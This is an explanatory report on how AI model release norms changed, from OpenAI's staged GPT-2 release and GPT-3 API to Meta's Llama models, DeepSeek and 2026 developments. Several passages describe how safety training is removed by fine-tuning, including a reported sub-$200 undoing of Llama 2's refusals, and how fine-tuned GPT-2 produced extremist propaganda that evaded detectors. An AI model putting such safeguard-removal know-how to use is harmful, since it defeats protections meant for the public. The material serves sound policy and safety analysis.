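# AI release norms from GPT-2 to open frontier weights, and how long today's deployment frameworks may last

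## What is a release norm, and what would it mean for one to last?

A release norm is a practice that AI developers follow, and expect each other to follow, when they make a new model available outside the company. It determines who may use the model and how. Since 2019, the accepted practice for strong language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, has changed several times. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, published GPT-2 in stages and then offered its successor only through OpenAI's own servers. Starting in 2023, Meta and later several Chinese companies let anyone download models that were increasingly close to the best. In 2026, both the developers that kept models on their own servers and those that offered downloads began to add restrictions.

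No official body sets these practices. Irene Solaiman (2023) noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the field had no standards organisation for release, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) still found in *Beyond the Binary* no commonly adopted standard for deciding which advanced models to open. A release norm therefore depends on developers imitating one another and on criticism of those who depart from it. In December 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model, v3.2, whose documentation did not mention any safety tests. In *The problem with DeepSeek*, the AI policy newsletter Transformer wrote that if the company had really skipped safety testing, this was extremely irresponsible. This criticism makes sense only if people already expect developers to test models before release.

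### What a person can do with downloaded weights

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

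An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Calling such a model "open source" usually overstates how open it is, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a hosted service, often using an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. The developer can log or refuse requests, limit how many a customer sends, and close the customer's account.

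Someone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer seeing how it is used. Hospitals and law firms may want this because their data stay on their own machines, but it also keeps the developer from seeing abuse. Holders of the weights can also retrain the model, for instance on a specialised task or a language the developer neglected. Some companies sell a limited form of retraining through an API, but it runs on servers they control.

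Retraining is also the usual way to remove safeguards. A developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and further training on harmful examples can undo the adjustment. Filters that check requests and answers on the company's servers are even easier to escape, because they are not included with the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to harmless work. The most promising defence is to remove harmful material from the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can resist malicious retraining ten times as effectively as protections added afterwards, though it also weakens some useful abilities.

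Hardware limits who can do all this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the largest models need so much computing power and skill that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. The barrier to running a model, as opposed to retraining it, may be lower than that suggests. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can run the 816-billion-parameter open-weight version of Meta's Muse Spark, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

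### From fully closed to fully open

Developers can release AI models with different degrees of openness. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, arranged the release options of 2018 to 2022 on a six-level gradient from closed to open. The more open a system is, the better outsiders can study and audit it, and the less control its developer has over misuse.

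| Level | What people outside the company can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read about the model, at most | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Obtain more of the system as time passes | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Type requests into an interface that the developer runs | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Call the model from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
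| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights on their own machines | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Also inspect and reuse the training data, code and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Each example is placed according to how its developer first released it. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 would count as downloadable today, so staged release describes movement along the gradient more than a position on it. That movement can be quick. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The largest version of GPT-2 had taken 264 days. Kimi K3's release looks staged, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether Moonshot used the eleven days to look for harm.

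Separately, a developer can gate a hosted service, an API or even a download by restricting it to approved users. Gating works best when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw access later. An approved user who downloads the model can pass the file to anyone.

Sources disagree about the top of the scale. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public, as fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it one step lower because its licence restricts some uses. *Beyond Release* (2025) also distinguishes availability from practical access, since a person may be allowed to download a model but lack the computers or skill to use it. For the history of release norms, the most important boundary is between API access and downloadable weights, because a developer cannot take back weights that others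 have downloaded.

### Why publication is permanent for one model and not for the next

Developers who keep a model's weights private can update safety filters, watch for patterns of abuse, revoke access or shut the system down, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Once they publish the weights, they can't do any of this with the copies people download. They can offer a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

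Websites can stop hosting a file, which hinders casual users but does not remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere. People discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model eventually disappeared from its official source but still circulates widely, as Transformer reported. Licences are a weak substitute for control. Meta's terms forbade military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway, according to Özcan and colleagues.

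A developer can even lose control of a model before it releases the weights. Stability AI planned to offer the original Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and release the weights later, but someone leaked them twelve days after the service opened.

Tse and colleagues describe open-weight release as one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This applies to each model separately, so a company that has published every model so far can still withhold the next one. For example, Meta let the public download its Llama models, including Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it introduced Muse Spark and kept the weights private, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta then published the Muse Spark weights in October 2026.

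A decision to stop publishing weights therefore affects only later, stronger models, because the ones already published stay in circulation. But if developers stop keeping weights private, they can publish the weights of their old models as well as their new ones.

### Habits, intentions, policies and laws

People who say that release practice "has changed" may mean any of four things, and these can change at different speeds.

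A habit is what a developer does release after release, and it shows in the dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording, for each model, when the developer announced it, when hosted access began, when the weights became available and when particular kinds of users could use it in practice. The first three dates show the same habit for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights were all available on the day of the announcement.

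A stated intention is what a company's leaders say they will do or think is wise, and it is easy to change. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts that around the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, OpenAI's position was that open-sourcing extremely powerful AI made no sense, and that everyone would find this obvious within a few years. In August 2025, OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights. It kept its strongest models closed, so it still applied its earlier argument to them, but no longer to weaker models.

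A written policy is a published document that ties decisions to conditions. The main kind is the frontier safety framework, which many companies adopted after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang describes these frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which a company must apply a safeguard named in advance if tests show that a model has crossed a set threshold of dangerous ability. The safeguard may be limiting access to verified users or not releasing the model at all. The company can rewrite its policy, or release a model without showing that it has applied the policy. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework.

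A law binds developers whether or not they agree with it. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require developers of advanced models to document or disclose how they manage risk. Neither sets a general rule on whether a company should publish weights.

Legal force does not guarantee that a release norm will last. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed reporting requirements on developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A president can issue or cancel an executive order without a vote in Congress, so in this respect it is closer to a company policy than to a statute.

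### When a change is a revision and when it is a reversal

The definition of a release norm used here starts with what the public can get, by default, of a developer's strongest new model. That may be nothing, access for approved users only, hosted access for anyone, or the weights. Developers adjust their release practices constantly, so counting every adjustment as the end of a norm would make all norms look short-lived.

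A revision keeps the answer but changes the terms, such as the tests before release, the price, the licence or the waiting time. A delay counts as a revision only if the developer treats it as a step toward publishing the delayed model. A reversal changes the answer itself, and dates from the first model the developer handles the new way.

Meta's release of Muse Spark in April 2026 is a clear case of a developer's practice reversing while its stated intention barely changed. Meta had released its previous strongest models with weights, but it offered Muse Spark only through its own apps and a private API preview for selected partners. It said it hoped to open-source future versions, but that was not a step toward publishing Muse Spark's weights.

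Meta's next steps show why the definition refers to the strongest model. In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop and trained on the outputs of the still-closed Muse Spark. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Under the definition, this was not yet a reversal, because Meta's strongest model remained closed. The release of Muse Spark's weights on 15 October was a second reversal if Meta had nothing stronger in service by then.

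DeepSeek is a borderline case. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported in *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that it would open even its most powerful models. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to release weights only if its analysis confirms a documented margin of safety. Approving a model for the website or the API does not approve its weights for download. The Brazilian magazine Exame pointed out in *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) that the policy does not close any particular model.

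By the definition, this is a revision rather than a reversal, because DeepSeek has added a condition but has not yet withheld a model that it would earlier have published. There is a serious case for calling it a reversal, since an unconditional promise has become conditional and a business that plans to build on DeepSeek's next model should already allow for the company refusing to release it. Dating reversals by what developers do lets outsiders check the dates, but some practices will appear to continue for a while after developers have prepared to abandon them.

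A practice lasts until it is reversed, and the period from its start to its reversal is called a spell. If the practice is still in force, we know only the minimum length of its spell. Each spell is specific to whoever follows the practice. Meta's reversal in April ended its own practice but not that of open-weight developers in general. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3 three months later.

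### Why the lifetime of a norm matters

Plans for AI safety often assume that models will keep being released as they are now. Tse and colleagues reviewed an earlier risk-management framework, which one of their own organisations had helped to write, and found that many of its protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. Those protocols fail if the developer publishes the weights. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to begin with closed or limited access and to publish weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm, which helps only if developers are willing to wait. Rules that take effect at public release never apply to a company's best model if the company keeps it for internal use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research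 Priorities* (2026) calls for ways to make outside authorities aware of important internal deployments. Even a careful description of current practice can go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that Meta had continued to release its Llama models with open weights, but two months later Meta kept Muse Spark closed.

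## How did practice move from publishing GPT-2 in stages to offering GPT-3 only through an API?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish it in full. AI labs at the time routinely shared their data, code and trained models, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language*. Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, thought this was the first time a lab had refused to do so in the name of safety. OpenAI had published the full model by November. It offered its next model, GPT-3, in June 2020, but only through an API on its own servers.

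### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained four versions on 8 million web pages. The versions differ in their number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI treated size as a rough guide to danger and published the smallest first.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
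|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

In February the company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls the decision to withhold it an experiment and admits that the company was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do. It promised to return to the subject in six months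 but set no date for publishing a larger model.

In February, OpenAI refused to publish its strongest model and promised only a discussion. It turned that refusal into a delay in May, when it updated the announcement to describe a gradual release of the whole family of models, with time after each stage to study the effects. The term "staged release" first appeared in that update.

OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and it thought many groups could already train something similar. It said it was watching how easily different users could get coherent text, how soon others might replicate and publish the larger models, signs of real use and misuse, and demand for beneficial uses. It also began sharing the two largest models privately with AI and security researchers.

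By August OpenAI had seen little misuse and a range of useful applications, including grammar correction and code completion, and it published the 774-million-parameter model. It planned to release the last model within a few months, but warned that findings from its research partners or malicious use of the newly published model could change the plan.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, other developers had already released larger models. OpenAI said it was completing the staged release anyway to give future developers a full test case to learn from and to let researchers study how to detect the model's output.

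### How convincing the text was

The most direct evidence on harm came from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, who tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their early experiments, a person picked the best outputs, as a propagandist might. In one group of readers, 72% judged the chosen GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

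A follow-up in October removed the human editor. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the release, includes the full study. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. A script removed stray advertisements and similar text. About 200 people per model, recruited online, each read one story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10.

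The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Only the first gap was statistically significant. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because it concluded that doing so would add little to the danger of the 774-million model it had already published.

That argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do, and it has a weakness in a staged release because each stage raises the baseline for the next. By the time the follow-up measured the larger jump in credibility, from 355 million to 774 million parameters, both models were already public. Kreps and McCain also expected the smaller gap, between the 774-million-parameter model and the full model, to become significant with more respondents. They found that the full model's best stories did better than its average suggested, with 19 of 200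 readers giving it perfect marks, against 14 for the next size down. The follow-up compared the models only with each other, so a score of 6.91 doesn't show how close the text came to real journalism.

The written comments are stronger evidence. Some readers suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

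### Detection and extremist propaganda

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, websites could filter it. OpenAI's simple detector from May was less accurate on text from larger models. With no restrictions on which next words the models could generate, it correctly classified 88% of passages for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. By November, OpenAI had retrained RoBERTa, a language model suited to analysing text, as a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest model's output.

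A detection rate of 95% would be too low for a large website. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector errs equally often on both kinds. It would catch 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. OpenAI's detector also did worse on short texts, falling to around 90% at about 70 English words, and anyone could download it and practise evading it. OpenAI therefore recommended using it together with human judgment and metadata, such as how quickly an account posts.

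The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied deliberate misuse of GPT-2. Its researchers collected texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and fine-tuned, or further trained, a copy of the model on each. They then checked whether the new outputs used each ideology's characteristic vocabulary and whether a sorting algorithm could separate them by topic, which it mostly could. The outputs were sometimes inconsistent. For example, the model trained on right-wing extremism produced a passage that called for the destruction of Christianity before it returned to attacking Islam.

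Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. When the researchers tested GROVER, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that writes and detects fake news, its accuracy dropped steeply on the fine-tuned outputs. But GROVER almost never labeled human writing as machine-generated, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be good reason for suspicion.

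The study showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI reported this on the day it published the full model. The study did not test whether the propaganda persuaded anyone or was better than what extremists already wrote.

### The search for misuse

OpenAI also looked for misuse of the model by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate, and by talking to security experts and officials. It found people discussing misuse, mostly after the publicity in February, but they seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. In November the company had still seen only discussion of spam and phishing, with no code and no actual cases.

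Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could miss some abusers. They divided possible abusers into three tiers: people with few skills, programmers able to build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups such as those working for states. Public forums provide some evidence about the first two tiers but very little about the third, which they considered the most likely to have both the means and the motive. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The search supported only the narrow conclusion that amateurs were not rushing to misuse GPT-2, and OpenAI relied on that conclusion when it released the rest.

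Another problem was that OpenAI alone decided which partners got access. Its standard agreement required them to report on their work every four weeks and to submit any paper 30 days before sending it to a publisher, though OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later recommended that a neutral board choose who gets early access in a staged release, because auditors who fear losing access may hesitate to share unflattering results.

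### How long the delay kept others out

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated what it would cost to copy the model. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he put the cost of renting 80 graphics processors for a month at about $50,000, and thought trial and error might double this. He expected copying the model to take another organisation at least a couple of months.

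By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. But nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. Some groups that could have done so followed OpenAI's example. GROVER's developers held back its largest versions at first, and Hugging Face decided not to release some of its own models.

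Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it. He changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Leahy explains in his *Addendum* (2019) that his copy was weaker than the original, but that releasing it might still have some effect and would undermine his message.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite decision in August and published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had no experience in language modelling, but they adapted GROVER's code, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and trained the model with about $50,000 of computing. *OpenGPT-2*, their write-up with colleagues, reported results close to OpenAI's on most of the datasets tested. They argued that a delay protects people only if a model is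 hard to copy, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

OpenAI's refusal kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months, and for the remaining roughly two months people could download a close substitute. Cost alone would probably not have delayed publication that long. Several groups could have published sooner but chose to wait, and this norm held until one capable group disagreed with it. Communication was poor on both sides. Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to ask OpenAI about technical details without success, while OpenAI complained that it could rarely find out how far other replications had got.

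### What the critics said

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. Anima Anandkumar, a prominent machine learning researcher, accused it of using the danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, another machine learning researcher, wrote on his blog Approximately Correct that GPT-2 was good but ordinary work, of a kind that dozens of equally strong labs might produce within a month or two. He could not see what withholding it achieved. The timing of the press coverage added to the suspicion. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, a common way to announce research, so alarming stories appeared all at once, as The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* describes.

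Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered Anandkumar that the company was worried about impersonation and fabricated news. OpenAI had already given a better reply to the point about replication in its original announcement, where it said that it expected others to catch up and wanted only to gain some time. Lipton thought this reply unconvincing and the publicity a poor way to begin a serious discussion, but he accepted that OpenAI's researchers might be sincerely concerned. On timing, the following months went somewhat better for OpenAI than he had predicted.

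Hugh Zhang objected on different grounds, arguing that withholding GPT-2 would slow society's adjustment to machine-written text. He thought governments must restrict destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, because knowing about them does not protect anyone. But he thought deceptive technologies, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once people know what they can do, and he expected society to adjust to machine-written text as it had to Photoshop. He also feared that other labs would copy OpenAI's decision and end the open culture that lets researchers build on each other's work and check each other's claims. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

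*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, argued that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The Cornell comments give this some support, since readers in 2019 clearly had not learned to suspect a machine. They also fit Zhang's view, because his remedy was to make people aware. The press coverage that other critics disliked may have done more for public awareness than quietly publishing the weights would have.

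The charge that withholding GPT-2 seriously held back research also conflicts with Lipton's view that the model was unremarkable, since researchers would lose little by waiting for an unremarkable model. Howard came closest to weighing the benefits of delay against its harms. He valued the time to prepare, and compared it to the practice in computer security of warning defenders about a flaw before publishing the details. But the people he feared most, such as a foreign government trying to sway an election, could easily spend $100,000 on reproducing the model, while small organisations that might build defences could not. He ended by saying that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

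### GPT-3 and the three reasons for an API

OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020 with models from the GPT-3 family. The largest had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. People had to apply for access, and The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the service would start as a free, two-month private trial.

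OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the largest models were so expensive and difficult to run that only big companies could have used the weights, while a hosted service would let smaller ones benefit. Third, a hosted service would let OpenAI respond to misuse. The company could not foresee every use of the model, so it thought starting with few users and adding more was safer than publishing weights it could never take back.

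The third reason relied on controls that did not exist for GPT-2. By September 2020 OpenAI required a review before any customer's application could go live. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the product was. They were more concerned about a tool that let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject than one that kept a person in the loop or limited output length. OpenAI would cut off access if it later found that an application caused harm through harassment, spam or deception, or lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse by its users.

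Hosting its models later let OpenAI act against a kind of abuser that its 2019 forum searches could not reach. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and had disrupted their operations. It said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public. OpenAI was arguing for its own business model, but the technical point holds. The case can't show how many abusers went undetected.

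It is less clear which reason was decisive. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had published GPT-2 in full because it had seen no significant misuse. The same rule would suggest publishing GPT-3 after a trial period, but the API announcement contained no such plan. GPT-3 was much more capable, so OpenAI could reasonably want more caution. But OpenAI had also created a for-profit division in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, to pay for computing and staff. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* reported that some observers immediately suspected this was why OpenAI had withheld the model. The full release of GPT-2 that November counts against that suspicion, but for GPT-3, OpenAI itself listed the commercial motive first among its reasons.

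### The Microsoft licence and the end of the waitlist

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had built the supercomputer used to train it. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, whereas OpenAI (2020) wrote that it covered Microsoft's own products and services and that API customers would notice no change.

These statements are compatible because other companies could still send requests to GPT-3 through the API, while Microsoft could use the technology itself in its products. Though neither company mentioned it, the licence also made OpenAI less likely ever to publish the weights, because an exclusive right to a model is worth little once anyone can download it.

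OpenAI kept a waitlist for the API until 18 November 2021, 525 days after the API opened. GPT-2's staged release had lasted almost exactly half as long. Once the waitlist ended, any developer in a supported country could sign up and start using the API. Tens of thousands of developers were already using it by then, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* noted that they had built more than 300 applications by March 2021.

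OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more reliably, a free content filter, and experience in monitoring use and reviewing applications before launch. It still banned whole categories of use, including political campaigning and adult content. It said it banned adult content because its systems could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. It offered no studies like those from Cornell and Middlebury to show that the safeguards worked, so outsiders largely had to take the company's word.

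### What changed between the two models

OpenAI released both models gradually and gave safety as a reason both times. It published GPT-2 in increasingly large versions, each of which anyone could download, until the full model's weights were public. It offered the largest GPT-3 model from the start, but kept control of it and had users send requests through an API. OpenAI admitted more users over time, until anyone in a supported country could use the model.

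Under this report's definition of a release norm, OpenAI reversed its practice on 11 June 2020. In November 2019 the public could get the weights of GPT-2, then OpenAI's strongest model. Seven months later, only approved users could use GPT-3, through a hosted service. Removing the waitlist was a revision, because OpenAI had said at launch that it planned to broaden access over time.

OpenAI could not undo a GPT-2 release, so it had to gather its evidence before each one. With an API, it could open access first, learn from what customers did, and tighten the rules afterwards. This gave the company much better information about misuse than searching forums had, but most of that information was now in its own logs. Researchers who wanted to examine GPT-3 had to ask OpenAI for access. Its academic access programme started with very few researchers and had tens of thousands of applicants by September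 2020.

In August 2019 OpenAI predicted that staged release, combined with sharing models among partners, would probably become a foundation of responsible publication. After GPT-2, however, it released no open-weight language model until gpt-oss in 2025, though it continued to publish weights for other kinds of system, such as the speech recogniser Whisper.

### Open copies of GPT-3

As with GPT-2, others set out to build what OpenAI had withheld. Connor Leahy, who had kept his replication of GPT-2 private, co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that published the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in June 2021 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, which had as many parameters as GPT-3. Meta let anyone download the smaller models in the series but gave the largest only to researchers who applied. BLOOM followed in July 2022 with 176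 billion parameters, and anyone who accepted its licence could download the weights.

Outsiders had taken about six months to publish a model of GPT-2's size. They took almost two years to publish one of GPT-3's size, and longer to publish one that people could use without applying for access. The difference in scale probably explains the delay, since two students with donated computing could not train a model a hundred times larger. By late 2021, OpenAI also offered versions of GPT-3 that followed instructions better than the original, so developers who matched the 2020 model were still behind what OpenAI's customers were using.

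### GPT-4 and the missing technical details

People who tried to replicate GPT-2 and GPT-3 could at least read how OpenAI had built them. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's parameter count, architecture and training data mixture. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* described the model's test results and some of its risks, but withheld its size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding these details.

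In February 2019 OpenAI treated a technical paper as the part that was safe to share. Four years later it withheld much of what such a paper would normally contain, and it openly cited competition, which the GPT-2 announcement had not mentioned, as well as safety. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two reasons apart, because the same details would help both a rival company and a reckless one. OpenAI said it planned to give more information to third parties who could advise it on weighing both concerns against the scientific value of openness.

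## How did near-frontier weights become free to download?

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Its paper described the architecture, the training method and the training data, which came entirely from public sources. Eighteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model. Researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry could apply for LLaMA's weights, and those Meta approved had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta had offered OPT-175B on similar terms the year before.

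LLaMA attracted attention because it performed well for a model with few parameters. Meta trained small models on much more text than usual, which made them more expensive to train but cheap to run. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

### The LLaMA leak

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the LLaMA weights on the anonymous forum 4chan. People could download them through BitTorrent, a system in which users copy pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies but kept its application process for access, which it said still balanced responsibility with openness.

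Outsiders soon ran and modified these models on small budgets. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by one of OpenAI's models, for less than $600 in total.

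In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. They worried about fraud, malware and harassment, and thought Meta should have known that the weights would spread. Meta made its next model available to everyone six weeks later.

It is hard to tell how much the leak contributed to that decision. Meta had seen thousands of programmers improve LLaMA for free, which gave it a good reason to invite more people to do the same. But it had published weights and software for years, so it might have released Llama 2's weights anyway.

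### Llama 2 and its licence

Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, in versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Anyone could download them after filling in a short form and accepting the licence, and businesses could use them for free. Under the earlier definition of a release norm, this reversed Meta's practice, because the public could now get the weights of its strongest language model.

Llama 2's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to get Meta's permission, a condition that affected only a few of the largest technology companies. The licence also barred everyone from using Llama 2's output to improve other language models, and a separate policy banned uses such as weapons development and fraud. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, objected to Meta calling the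 model open source, because an open-source licence can't exclude particular users or uses.

Llama 2, which Meta made available for download, was close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, but well behind GPT-4, the best closed model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9%, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. When Llama 2 was released, GPT-4 was in the middle of its lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That lead lasted about a year, until early 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

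Meta also held back a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it had not had enough time for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Meta had trained the chat versions to refuse dangerous requests, but in October 2023 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported undoing this training in the 13-billion-parameter version for less than $200.

### Llama 3.1 405B and Zuckerberg's letter

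A year later Meta had nearly closed the gap. It published Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, after training it on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with over 16,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors. In Meta's tests the model scored 88.6% on MMLU, against 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta also loosened the licence to let developers train other models on Llama's output, provided the new models' names began with "Llama", but it kept the limit of 700 million users.

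On the same day, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, explaining why Meta was giving away such an expensive model. He expected AI to develop the way operating systems had. Large companies once developed their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux, which anyone could modify, eventually became the industry standard. He argued that customers could adapt an open model to their needs, keep their data private, and avoid relying on a supplier that might change the model or its price. He estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines cost about half as much as using GPT-4o.

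His reasons for Meta were more specific. Apple's iPhone rules had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor for AI too. Meta's business was not selling access to models, so publishing them would not reduce its revenue. He also thought competition was so close that Meta would lose little advantage by giving away any one model. These reasons reflected the conditions of 2024 and would weaken if Meta began selling access or if its models became much better than everyone else's. In April 2026, Meta kept Muse Spark closed.

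On safety, Zuckerberg distinguished accidental from deliberate harm. He expected outside scrutiny to reduce accidents. He relied on larger institutions to stop individuals or small groups from deliberately misusing a model, because those institutions could run equally good models on far more computing power. He thought secrecy would not work against states such as China, because their spies could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. He therefore expected closing models to hurt mainly universities and small companies.

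The point about theft is reasonable for states with capable spies, but it does not show that criminals or terrorists could get hold of a closed model. The point about defence holds only if defenders benefit at least as much as attackers when both have the same model. In computer security, a defender has to guard against every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. Zhang cites early expert polling that suggests attackers may gain more, at least in the short term.

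### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this type of model four months earlier with o1-preview, but had explained little about its training and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

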